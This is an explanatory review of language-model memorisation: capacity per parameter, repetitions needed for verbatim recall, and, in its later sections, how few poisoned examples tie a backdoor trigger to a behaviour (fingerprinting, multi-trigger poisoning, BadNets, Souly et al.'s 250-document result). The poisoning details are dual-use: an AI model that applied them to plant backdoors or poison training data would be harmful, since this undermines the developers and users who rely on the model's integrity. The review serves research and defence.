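Other researchers have measured different kinds of storage and found lower figures. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, counted facts instead of tokens. They generated biographies of invented people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and gender. Those details contain 47.6 bits of information per person. For a million people with names picked from 160 million possibilities, each name adds about 7 bits. To find how much a model had stored, they added up its loss on the tokens that state the names and facts, and ignored connecting phrases such as "was born on".

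GPT-2-type models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters stored a peak of just over 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. Every model learned a dataset almost perfectly if it needed no more than 1.8 bits per parameter. At that rate, memorising 55 bits about each of a million people would take a model of about 30 million parameters.

Part of the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter probably comes from what the two groups counted. In the random sequences, every token of a fixed string counted towards the total. The biographies used varied wording, and what the models learned about the wording didn't count. After further training on question-and-answer pairs, the models could also answer questions about the people, which takes more than reciting a sentence.

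Models stored 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, in any wording, but only 1 bit with 100 such exposures. Junk in the training data reduced capacity for rare facts much further. With seven tokens of junk for every useful one, models that had 100 exposures to each useful fact stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. With 1,000 exposures, the loss was only a factor of 1.3. Allen-Zhu and Li reduced the twentyfold loss to a factor of two by putting a special token at the start of every useful passage, much as a web address might mark a reliable source. Measurements on data without junk therefore overstate how much a model will store about rare facts in a mixed dataset.

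Rounding each parameter of a trained model to 8 bits lost almost no knowledge, so each 8-bit parameter still held about 2 bits of knowledge. Rounding to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

The lowest figure, 0.785 bits per parameter, comes from *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026), a study of grokking, in which a network fits its training data and learns the general rule only much later. The study measured capacity in small transformers trained on random labels, and several features of the set-up probably lowered the result. The models had only about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters. Training combined strong weight decay with dropout, which randomly disables part of the network at each step, and both discourage memorisation. Each example also had just one label to store, worth 6.8 bits. The measure counts only the label information, although the network also had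 to tell thousands of random inputs apart to attach the right labels. Song and Ye wanted a baseline for their own models under their own training conditions, so the figure should not be read as a limit on transformers.

They used it to show that the time a model needs to memorise a dataset depends mainly on how full the model will be. Writing f for the dataset's information as a fraction of the model's capacity:

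epochs to memorise ≈ 12 × e^(11.1 f)

A dataset that takes up a tenth of capacity needs about 37 epochs, and one that takes up half needs about 3,100. The curve was fitted to experiments with f between about 0.02 and 0.5, and nobody has derived it from theory. It accounts for an earlier observation that larger models memorise a given dataset faster, since the same data takes up less of their capacity.

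Fine-tuning raises the question of capacity in another form, because it often changes only a small number of parameters. A LoRA adapter leaves a weight matrix W frozen and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

new matrix = W + (a / r) × B × A

Here a is a fixed scale and r, the rank, is the width of the thin matrices, so a higher rank means more trainable parameters. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) repeated the random-sequence test with such adapters on a 2.2-million-parameter model. The adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter. Training all the model's weights gave 3.95 bits per parameter, close to the float32 figure from Morris and colleagues.

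The position of the trainable parameters mattered as well as their number. Adapters with about 37,000 parameters stored 3.06 bits per parameter on the MLP layers and 2.03 on the attention layers. Tan and colleagues point out that only the MLP adapter directly changes the vector at the current position. They also found that the frozen base model can limit how much an adapter stores. On a randomly initialised base, an adapter stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, because the base could not produce confident predictions whatever the adapter did. Adding one trainable number to scale up the outputs raised this to 3.23.

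How much of this capacity a model uses depends on the training objective. Tan and colleagues planted secrets in the answers of a training task and trained the same adapter in two ways. With supervised fine-tuning, which trains on the answers, the model stored 92% of the bits in two-digit secrets. With reinforcement learning, which only rewards the model's own attempts, it stored none, because it rarely or never guessed a secret and so never received a reward for one.

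| Study | What the models stored | Conditions | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random sequences | 16-bit parameters | 3.51 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random sequences | 32-bit parameters | 3.83 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts about people | 1,000 exposures | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts about people | 100 exposures | 1 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels | Tiny models, strong regularisation | 0.785 |
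| Tan and colleagues | Random sequences | LoRA adapters | 2.0–3.4 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random sequences | Fine-tuning of all weights | 3.95 |

Nobody has run these tests on a full-size commercial model, but the link between size and storage appears across a wide range of model sizes. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 models with published weights, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on factual questions at seven levels of obscurity. The questions covered facts that a model cannot work out, such as the year a minor museum opened. Each tenfold increase in parameters raised the share of correct answers by about the same number of percentage points. This logarithmic growth is compatible with a fixed number of bits per parameter, because the questions were spread evenly over the levels of obscurity and models had to be larger to answer each more obscure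 level.

Newer models did no better on this test than older ones of the same size, although they reason far better. Li concludes that improved training can compress skills but not arbitrary facts. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for any one token, the total number of parameters predicted the score better than the number in use. An estimate of a model's size from its score can be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, so the test is little help in working out the exact number of bits per parameter.

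### What the theorems allow

Mathematical results seem to allow far more storage than any of these experiments found. In *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, Kajitsuka and Sato (2024) prove that a transformer can memorise one label for each of N sequences with roughly √N parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a million sequences with yes-or-no labels, √N is 1,000, whereas storing the same labels at 3.6 bits per parameter would take about 280,000 parameters.

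The proof builds such a network in three steps. First, a feed-forward network turns each token into a number, so that the numbers for each sequence have a different sum. One attention layer then averages the numbers in each sequence, which gives the sequence a unique number. Finally, a deep feed-forward network converts that number into the label. Sequence length hardly affects the parameter count, because the same small network processes every token.

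If each of the n tokens in a sequence needs its own label, which is closer to memorising a passage, about √(nN) parameters suffice. Both results assume a minimum distance between the vectors for different tokens. Without that assumption, the number of parameters must grow in proportion to N.

The small parameter count comes at the price of very long parameters. In this construction each one needs about √N bits, so the million labels take 1,000 parameters of 1,000 bits each, or a million bits in total. A simple counting argument shows that no design can do better. A model with P parameters of b bits each has at most 2^(P × b) possible settings. A million yes-or-no labels can take 2^1,000,000 different forms, and the model needs a different setting for each. Therefore:

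P × b ≥ N

Kajitsuka and Sato make the same point about their own network, which is close to optimal in total bits as well as in parameters. Real models have only 16 or 32 bits per parameter, so they cannot use this trick. The million labels need at least 62,500 parameters at 16 bits each, and about 280,000 at the measured capacity of 3.6 bits. *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities* (Yu, Gao and Zhang, 2025) proves that when a transformer has a fixed number of digits per parameter, the number of parameters must grow in proportion to N for some datasets and need not grow faster, apart from smaller factors. This holds whether or not the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer.

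A recent experiment appears to challenge proportional growth. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, trained one-layer transformers on random facts of the form (subject, relation, object), with no pattern linking them. For each of 11 datasets of 45 to 49,920 facts, they searched for the narrowest network that could recall every object. They tuned the training settings automatically and showed each fact up to 40,000 times. The width needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, and a statistical test rejected the other growth curves they tried, including a power law.

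At width d, the attention and MLP layers have 12d² + 15d parameters, which comes to 888 at d = 8. A transformer also has an embedding table, which holds d numbers for every token in the vocabulary. In this experiment each entity was its own token, so the vocabulary grew with the number of facts. At width 8, a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens needs 8,000 embedding parameters, nine times as many as the rest of the network. If the vocabulary grows in proportion to the number of facts N, and the width grows as log N, the table grows as N log N. The information in the facts grows at the same rate, because naming one of N objects takes log₂ N bits. The number of bits per parameter across the whole model then stays roughly constant.

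Basareh and colleagues suggest that large language models may hold much more knowledge than earlier estimates imply. Their result only weakly supports this, because a language model has a fixed vocabulary and cannot add a new embedding for every person or place it learns about. They have a stronger case that short training and poorly tuned settings lowered the capacity measured in earlier experiments, since the exposure results and the adapter experiments also show this effect.

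### The storage arithmetic

These figures make it possible to estimate how much of its training data a large model could contain. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters holds:

8 × 10⁹ × 3.6 bits = 28.8 × 10⁹ bits = 3.6 GB

Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. Its capacity of 28.8 billion bits, spread evenly over those tokens, is about 0.002 bits per token. If the data were random sequences like those in the capacity experiments, the model could store about 41 million of them, or 2.6 billion tokens, which is less than 0.02% of the total. A model of this size must therefore leave out almost everything that it cannot compress into general rules.

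Capacity seems less limiting for facts. At 2 bits per parameter, the same 8-billion-parameter model could hold 16 billion bits of knowledge, and Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion.

A trigger is tiny by comparison. Three tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 200,000 carry:

3 × log₂ 200,000 ≈ 3 × 17.6 ≈ 53 bits

Fifty-three bits would fill about 15 parameters, or two billionths of the model's 8 billion. Specifying which of a thousand existing abilities to switch on adds only 10 bits. In the worst conditions that Allen-Zhu and Li tested, with 100 exposures and seven times as much junk data, capacity was around a twentieth of a bit per parameter. Even then, 53 bits would need only about 1,000 parameters. Capacity therefore does not prevent a model from storing a single pairing of trigger and behaviour.

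This arithmetic omits most of the factors that determine whether the model will learn the pairing. An average of 0.002 bits per token does not show how a model divides its capacity, because it may store a licence notice completely and retain nothing specific about millions of other pages. The 53 bits also describe only the string. To act on it, the network must detect the three tokens in any surrounding text and change its output accordingly, and none of the capacity experiments tested that kind of storage.

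A model's capacity does not determine how fast training fills it. Capacity cannot explain, for instance, why about 250 examples can be enough to tie a trigger to a behaviour in models of very different sizes. Learning a new association may also damage existing ones, even when the model has plenty of room for all of them.

### How many triggers one model can hold

The largest counts of trigger-response pairs come from model owners who want to recognise their own models. Before releasing a model, an owner can train it to give an unusual response to a secret prompt, called a key. If a company later offers a suspiciously similar model, the owner sends it the keys and checks the responses. These pairs are called fingerprints, and the method comes from research on backdoors.

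In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) put 24,576 fingerprints into one copy of Llama 3.1 8B without significantly lowering its scores on a standard set of benchmarks. Each fingerprint paired a 16-token key with a one-token response. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so each token carries at most 17 bits and each fingerprint at most 289. All the fingerprints together contain at most 7.1 million bits, or 0.025% of the model's estimated capacity. The true figure is lower because the keys were fluent English and so partly predictable.

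Previous methods could teach a model only a few hundred pairs before its other abilities suffered. With ordinary English keys and randomly chosen responses, benchmark scores fell markedly beyond 256 pairs, even though the fingerprints used a negligible part of the model's capacity. Nasery and colleagues attribute this to how much training has to change the model. A random response contradicts the model's strong predictions about how an English sentence continues. Their own method chooses unusual but sensible responses and keeps the weights close to their original values during training. With 1,024 pairs and the same safeguards in both cases, the model scored 61.1 on the benchmarks with sensible responses and 55.8 with random ones.

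Keys made of random tokens did little damage even in large numbers, because they look so unlike normal input that learning them hardly affects the model's behaviour on useful tasks. The limit here was the harm to other behaviour, and rare strings cause little of it.

Some pairs disappear when the model trains further on other data. Of 8,192 fingerprints, a little over 60% survived a round of ordinary instruction training. When the model started with more fingerprints, a smaller share survived, but the total number that survived still rose.

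However, a fingerprint has a fixed prompt and a single fixed token, which makes it closer to a very short memorised passage than to a backdoor. Tests of triggers in new contexts have used far fewer triggers. Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, trained three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters to classify texts, for example as positive or negative reviews. The training data contained the trigger phrases "James Bond", "Martin King" and "Paris France", each in 150 examples with a deliberately wrong label.

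On classification tasks absent from training, a model trained with all three trigger phrases had trigger success rates of 88% to 99%, within 1.5 percentage points of the rates in models trained with a single trigger. "Tom Jerry", which was not a trigger, produced the target label about 20% of the time in both cases, which is the models' ordinary error rate on these tasks.

Similar triggers even reinforced each other. Sivapiromrat and colleagues trained further models on "James Bond" together with phrases whose tokens have similar embeddings, such as "Jim Bar" and "John Land". The full trigger gained little, but "James" alone worked 71% of the time, up from 43% when "James Bond" was the only trigger. With phrases whose embeddings were less similar, the figure stayed at 43%. This suggests the model learned one broad region of similar names instead of three separate strings, which would take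 less storage but make the trigger less precise.

All the triggers in a model were meant to cause the same kind of error, so the experiment does not show how many different target behaviours can coexist. Three triggers are also far too few to reveal a maximum. The fingerprinting experiments reached 24,576 pairs without finding a maximum, but only for single-token responses.

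## How many repetitions does it take to memorise a passage?

A model with plenty of unused capacity may still need many repetitions of a passage to reproduce it. Four copies of a random string were enough in one experiment, and 10,000 were too few in another. The number needed depends on how much other text the model trains on, when the copies come, how large the model is and how researchers test for the passage.

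### Canaries

In early experiments, Carlini and colleagues inserted some canaries into the training data once and others up to thousands of times. They trained each model as usual and then measured exposure, which is based on a canary's rank among the strings that could have filled the same slot.

In a translation model, a single insertion made the canary about 1,000 times as likely as it would be by chance, and four insertions were enough for the model to memorise it completely. In a word-level language model, a canary's exposure passed 30 once it appeared more than nine times, and the researchers could then extract it. Training with different settings gave almost the same final accuracy but a markedly different level of memorisation.

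Memorisation also varied between versions of a model trained on 500 megabytes of Wikipedia text with a canary inserted five times. The most accurate of the many versions memorised the canary well enough for it to be extracted, while others of similar accuracy memorised it less. In a smaller model, larger batches led to more memorisation even though the final loss hardly changed.

The largest test in "The Secret Sharer" used Smart Compose, a commercial model that suggests how to finish sentences in emails. Its training data contained more than a billion sequences, with canaries inserted up to 10,000 times. Even at 10,000 insertions, exposure reached only about 10, meaning the canary was 1,000 times as likely as before but still far too unlikely to extract. The model showed no measurable memorisation of canaries that made up about one in a billion sequences.

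Part of the explanation is that Smart Compose had so much data that training passed through it only once. What matters is how often training reaches the passage, which can be called the number of presentations:

presentations = copies in the data × epochs

The nine-digit number that ranked first among a billion candidates appeared only once in the training data, but the small model was trained on it once in every epoch, so this is not an example of memorisation from a single presentation.

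Carlini and colleagues put a canary near the start of the data, turned off shuffling and measured exposure after every batch. Exposure jumped after each batch that contained the canary, then fluctuated and mostly fell until the next epoch. After one epoch it was 3, so the canary was already eight times as likely as a typical alternative. After three epochs it was 8, which cut the number of guesses needed to find the canary more than a hundredfold. Memorisation therefore began in the first epoch, long before overfitting, which began only after the tenth epoch in their other run.

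### Duplicates in web text

Later researchers studied the duplicates that web text already contains. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, cite two findings from 2022 papers. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found a strong relationship between how often a sequence appeared in the training data and how often a model regenerated it. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* reports that extraction increases with the number of duplicates, model size and prompt length. A figure for the number of copies a model needs therefore means little unless the prompt length is also given.

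Natural duplicates are imperfect evidence because text that appears thousands of times often differs in other ways from text that appears once. Licence notices and templates, for example, are predictable, so a model might complete them easily even after seeing few copies. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research and concludes that word-for-word memorisation takes substantial repetition. Apparent cases of memorisation from one copy often turn out to be reconstructions of templates or common patterns. To separate the effect of repetition from the effect of the text, researchers have to randomise how often each passage appears.

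### Random assignment in pretraining

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) studied memorisation during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of general text. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text, into which they inserted book passages, Wikipedia extracts, invented biographies and test questions, each 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. To keep these counts accurate, they first removed web documents that overlapped with the insertions. Together, the insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller dataset and 0.016% of the larger one. As a control, they trained matching models without the insertions.

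The number of copies needed for memorisation to appear depended on how it was tested. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage produced a significant drop in loss, but the model began to reproduce a 100-token continuation exactly from a 50-token prompt only at 16 copies. One copy of a test question with its answer was enough to raise accuracy on three question sets, because picking the right answer requires far less stored information than reciting a passage.

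Membership inference is a finer measure, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. The larger model trained on 500 billion tokens scored 0.54 on passages from little-read books that appeared once, 0.56 with four copies, 0.73 with 16 and 0.996 with 64. The scores for biographies with the same numbers of copies were 0.54, 0.65, 0.90 and 1. The test could therefore barely detect text that appeared only once in a corpus of that size.

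Recall also depended on the prompt. When the training data contained 16 copies of a biography, the larger model trained on 100 billion tokens could almost always supply a missing detail if the prompt contained the rest of the text, but it did much worse with only the person's name. Each biography ended with a long random identifier. The models could continue this identifier when given the full biography, which shows they had stored it, but not when given only the name.

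The 8-billion-parameter model memorised more than the 1-billion-parameter one at every number of copies, and its memorisation became measurable with fewer copies. With the same number of copies, memorisation was weaker on nearly all tests when the corpus was five times as large. Wei and colleagues conclude that memorisation depends on how frequent a text is relative to the size of the corpus. Their comparison shows that the number of copies alone is not enough to predict memorisation. To show that only relative frequency matters, they would also need to find equal memorisation when the copies and the corpus grow by the same factor.

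### Repetition in fine-tuning

A model can memorise a passage from far fewer copies during fine-tuning, when it trains further on a smaller dataset after pretraining. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write documents about invented events in the style of news articles, blog posts, encyclopedia entries and other web text. They fine-tuned Llama and Gemma models on batches of 5% fiction and 95% ordinary web text, and tested whether a model could complete the last 50 tokens of a document word for word. The rate was near zero before fine-tuning and stayed there for documents held out of training, so word-for-word completions of the training documents could only come from memorisation.

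Larger models fitted the documents faster. After 500 updates, fewer than five epochs of the fiction, even the strongest models were well short of memorising every ending, but they memorised them all with further repetition. During this early period, their loss on held-out documents about the same events also fell, and they got better at multiple-choice questions about those events. With more repetition, loss on the held-out documents rose again while word-for-word recall continued to improve. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues made the fiction half or all of each batch, they saw only verbatim memorisation and no period of generalisation.

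To measure the effect of repetition, Noor and colleagues created 800 canaries, each an email address or phone number with text preceding it. They added each canary 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times to a set of about 75,000 fine-tuning examples, and all the copies together made up about a tenth of the data. They then trained four small models on the mixture for three epochs, using LoRA adapters. A canary counted as extracted if the model, prompted with the preceding text, produced the address or number under greedy decoding. The table gives averages over three training runs.

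| Model | 1 copy | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.8% | 9.1% | 46.9% | 88.1% | 94.0% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0% | 0.2% | 16.4% | 64.4% | 94.7% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.1% | 7.7% | 61.7% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.3% | 45.8% |

Each level used different canaries, so the ones with more copies could have been easier to learn. To rule this out, Noor and colleagues retrained Gemma 2 with the same 50 canaries at five levels. Repetition raised the share that could be extracted from zero with one copy to 36% with five copies, 90% with ten and 98% with fifty.

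Extraction rises steeply because a model has to get every token right. If it gives each correct token of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.9, the probability of the whole passage is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If further repetitions raise the probability per token to 0.99, the probability of the whole passage rises to about 60%. Steady learning of the tokens can therefore look like a sudden jump in extraction. This also helps explain why signs of memorisation can appear well before extraction. In this audit, exposure predicted poorly which canaries a model would reproduce, separating extracted canaries from the others with a score of 0.69, where 0.5 is chance.

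The differences between the models in the table depend on the training settings. In a second set of runs, Noor and colleagues chose the settings separately for each model to get the best performance on its ordinary tasks. Extraction with ten copies then rose from 1% to 94% for Gemma 3 and from 0% to 96% for VaultGemma. VaultGemma's developers had pretrained it with differential privacy, which protects the pretraining data but did not stop the model from memorising new examples during fine-tuning.

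Limiting the influence of each example also changes the number of repetitions needed for memorisation. Clipping, which caps the size of each example's gradient, cut the extraction rate with ten copies from 64.4% to 2.2% in Llama. With 50 copies, however, every canary was still extractable, and in Gemma 3 clipping raised the rate from 61.7% to 83.3%. Only differentially private fine-tuning, which adds random noise to the clipped gradients, kept extraction at zero in all four models, but it also lowered their accuracy on ordinary tasks, sometimes severely.

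### Why the thresholds differ

The results so far can be compared by the share of training sequences that contained a given passage, calculated below from the reported dataset sizes. The comparison is rough because a pretraining sequence can hold several documents, while a fine-tuning sequence may be a few sentences.

| Experiment | Copies | Presentations | Share of sequences | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
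| Carlini and colleagues, email model | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Not extractable |
| Wei and colleagues, 8B model, 100 billion tokens | 16 | 16 | 1 in 3 million | Exact recall of 100 tokens begins to show |
| Noor and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 30 | 1 in 8,300 | 88.1% extracted |
| Noor and colleagues, VaultGemma 1B | 50 | 150 | 1 in 1,700 | 45.8% extracted |

Memorisation in these rows does not consistently increase with the number of copies or their share of the training data. The email model, a recurrent network with only millions of parameters, failed to memorise a canary that was about 30 times as frequent as the passages in the second row. This is consistent with larger models memorising more, but the two experiments also differ in architecture, text and extraction method.

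Fine-tuning often needs fewer copies than pretraining, partly because it usually runs for several epochs, so ten copies in the audit meant 30 presentations. The dataset is also small, so the presentations are closer together. By a rough calculation, each ten-copy canary appeared about once every 130 updates, whereas 16 copies in the smaller pretraining run were about 3,000 updates apart. Finally, no further training follows fine-tuning that could weaken what the model has stored.

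The tests also differ in length. An email address is much shorter than a 100-token continuation, so extracting it requires fewer correct predictions in a row. If each correct token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token string has a probability of 35% and a 100-token string about 0.003%. Nobody has yet run the same canaries through both kinds of training with everything else held equal, so we can't tell how much each difference contributes.

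### Altered copies

Web text contains many near-copies, such as a news report with a new headline or a licence with a different name in it. If these count as repetitions, a count of exact duplicates underestimates how often a model has trained on a passage. The deletion experiment by Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues suggests that they do count, because the completions almost disappeared only when partial matches were removed along with the exact copies.

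Wei and colleagues also found, by accident, that repeating a sentence in training can help a model with unseen examples that share it. One of their test sets contained groups of examples with the same first sentence and different second sentences. Their check for duplicates missed this, so some members of a group appeared in training 16 times while others did not appear at all. Models trained without the insertions got almost none of these examples right, while models trained with them got more than half right, even among the examples that had never been in the data. Wei and colleagues rightly excluded this set from their analysis of corpus size.

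The sharing can also cause errors. Another test set consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences in which a small change reverses the answer. After training on one sentence from a pair, the models did worse on the other than on pairs they had never trained on, probably because they reused the stored answer where it was wrong.

Full paraphrases, by contrast, can make facts easier to retrieve in a new context. Wei and colleagues trained further models on many rewordings of each biography instead of exact copies. These models could also supply the personal details. With many repetitions, the larger one did better than the model trained on exact copies when the prompt contained only the name. However, models trained on paraphrased questions from a general-knowledge exam failed to answer the originals.

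Models also learn exact wording. Wei and colleagues took pairs of sentences with the same meaning and inserted only one of each pair into the training data. From about four copies, the models gave the inserted sentence a higher probability than the other more often than chance would predict. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also found that memorising a text differs from learning its content. Models trained on the structured outlines behind their fictional documents soon memorised the outlines but improved least on questions about the events. Models trained on documents in several styles memorised more slowly but answered the questions better.

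An altered copy therefore seems to reinforce whatever it shares with the original, helping the model recite the words if most of them are the same, or recall the facts if only those are the same. These experiments do not show how many altered copies have the same effect as one exact copy.

### Forgetting between repetitions

The drops in exposure between epochs were an early sign that models forget memorised text while training on other text. Wei and colleagues tested this directly in six 1-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. Each model received the same insertions, but only during one half or quarter of training. When all the copies came in the first quarter, the final model had not memorised them, although some texts had appeared 256 times. Copies in the last quarter led to more memorisation than the same number spread over the whole run.

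Both models had their copies packed equally close together, so the difference comes from timing. Larger updates late in training can't explain it, because the learning rate fell throughout. The first model made about 36,000 updates after the last possible copy, and during those updates its memory of the passages dropped below what the tests could detect. Checkpoints saved along the way show this decline.

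A simplified calculation shows how forgetting makes spacing important. Suppose that each presentation adds one unit of memory strength, and that strength then decays exponentially with a time constant of T updates. If successive copies are g updates apart, the strength just after a copy levels off at

strength = 1 / (1 − e^(−g/T))

If T were 3,000 updates (an invented value), 16 evenly spaced copies would reach a strength of 1.6 in the run on 100 billion tokens, which had 48,000 updates and so 3,000 between copies. In the run on 500 billion tokens, which had 238,500 updates, the same 16 copies would be almost 15,000 updates apart and reach 1.0, no more than a single copy would. With 256 copies, the strength would be 16.5 in the shorter run and 3.7 in the longer one. If all the copies came in the first quarter of the shorter run, less than a hundred-thousandth of their strength would remain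 at the end.

This reproduces the effects of corpus size and timing, but real forgetting may not be exponential, and T probably differs between texts and models. T also determines whether the number of copies or their share of the data matters more. When T is short compared with the training run, strength depends on the gap between copies, and therefore on their share of the data. When T is much longer than the run, almost nothing fades, so strength grows with the number of copies.

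Apart from forgetting, timing matters because models seem to absorb new text more readily at some stages of training than at others. According to research reviewed by Biderman and colleagues, they do so most readily about 10–20% of the way through, even though they have more unused capacity before that. A very early model may lack the knowledge of language needed to encode a passage. But Biderman and colleagues also cite evidence that later checkpoints memorise more readily, including text unlike the rest of the training data. These findings are hard to reconcile, and they call for a theory that combines spare capacity, competence in language and competition from other data.

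Researchers predicted that models would better memorise data seen later in training, but their first experiments found no such effect, and only refined methods confirmed it. Biderman and colleagues also report that memorisation scores rise sharply at the end of training, and that models forget earlier data unless they are trained on it again.

How model size affects forgetting is less clear. Wei and colleagues' larger model memorised more at every number of copies, which could mean that it stored more from each presentation, forgot more slowly, or both. They varied the timing only in 1-billion-parameter models, so their data cannot separate these possibilities.

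### Two hundred books

For most widely used models, outsiders do not know how often a text appeared in training. Without these counts, *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of 200 books 14 models with published weights had memorised. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers are known to have used for training.

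The researchers moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time, which gave about 27,000 sequences for *The Great Gatsby*. For each sequence, they calculated the probability that the model would continue the first 50 tokens with exactly the next 50. They counted a sequence as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. They used heavily overlapping windows because they did not know where the books had been divided for training.

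By this measure, most of the models had not memorised most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Cooper and colleagues prompted it with the first few words of the Harry Potter book and, without random sampling, generated a nearly perfect copy of the whole book.

A model's size and general training settings are the same for every book, so they cannot explain why it memorises some books more than others. Repetition is the obvious candidate. A famous novel may be in the data in several editions, and its best-known passages may also appear in reviews, study guides and quotations. Ma, Domingo and colleagues found in *Memorization* that extraction rates for books in the Llama 3 70B family of models correlate with the books' popularity, which they take as a sign of likely duplication.

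Popular books might also be easier to memorise because a model trains on so much discussion of their characters and plots. Wei and colleagues tested this by inserting passages from popular and unpopular books into the training data equally often. Popularity made no noticeable difference in their smaller model and only a slight one in the larger. This favours repetition as the explanation, though popularity might matter more in a model with 70 billion parameters.

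The results for the 200 books therefore fit the controlled experiments, but they cannot establish how many copies it takes to memorise a passage. Cooper and colleagues did not set the number of copies, and popularity is only a rough substitute for it. The number also cannot be worked out from an extraction rate, because the effect of a given number of copies depends on the size of the corpus, the number of epochs and how late in training the last copy appeared. A low rate is even harder to interpret, because the book may have been absent from the data, or it may have appeared many times early in training and then been forgotten.

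## How many examples does it take to tie a trigger to a behaviour?

Researchers first built triggers into image classifiers and usually stated the number of trigger examples as a percentage of the training data. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg began with the handwritten digits of MNIST. Their trigger was a bright pixel, or a small pattern of pixels, in a corner that is dark in every ordinary image. They added mislabelled copies of some training images, marked with the trigger, to the training data and retrained a standard network.

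In 90 runs, one for each ordered pair of digits, the network learned to classify one marked digit as another, with an error rate of at most 0.09%. In a harder version, it classified each marked digit as the next one up more than 99% of the time. Its accuracy on unmarked images hardly changed, so a routine test would not have revealed the trigger. Gu and colleagues then trained a street-sign detector that classified more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when the signs carried a picture about the size of a Post-it note. The detector made the same mistake on a photograph of a real stop sign near their office after they stuck a yellow note on it.

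A larger share of marked images made the trigger more reliable and the network less accurate on unmarked ones. The trigger still worked when marked images made up 10% of the training set, or roughly 6,000 of MNIST's 60,000 images. Another early paper, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), measured success against the number of examples added, but many later researchers reported only a percentage.

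If tying a trigger to a behaviour takes a fixed percentage of the training data, larger language models need more trigger examples, because developers train them on more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 experiment in which trigger examples made up 0.1% of the pretraining data. At that rate, and with documents of the average length that Souly's group used, a model trained on 12 billion tokens would need about 7,000 trigger examples, and one trained on 260 billion tokens would need about 155,000.

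### Seventy-two models

Souly and colleagues tested whether the requirement really grows in this way. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving each about 20 tokens of text per parameter. This ratio, often called Chinchilla-optimal, comes from earlier research on how to get the best model from a fixed amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice as much text. Each set-up had versions with 100, 250 and 500 trigger examples, and each version had three runs with different random seeds:

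4 sizes + (2 sizes × 2 extra amounts of text) = 8 set-ups

8 set-ups × 3 counts × 3 seeds = 72 models

The target behaviour was gibberish. Each trigger example consisted of ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens, and the researchers placed these examples at random points in the training data. They chose gibberish because a model can produce it straight after pretraining, while many other behaviours appear only once it has learned to follow instructions.

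To test a model, Souly and colleagues had it continue 300 passages from outside the training data, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the average loss in bits per token. Text with a perplexity of 200 is as hard to predict as random picks from 200 equally likely tokens. They judged the text noticeably worse once the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

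With 100 trigger examples, the backdoor failed. With 250, it worked at every model size, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. Those examples had an average length of 1,680 tokens, so:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

600-million-parameter model: 420,000 / 12 billion = 0.0035% of the training data

13-billion-parameter model: 420,000 / 260 billion = 0.00016% of the training data

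The largest model therefore learned the trigger even though trigger examples made up a more than 20 times smaller share of its data than of the smallest model's. The models also learned it at similar points in training. Because the trigger examples were evenly spread, every model had trained on about half of them by the midpoint of its run. With 500 examples, the results from all the runs overlapped throughout training.

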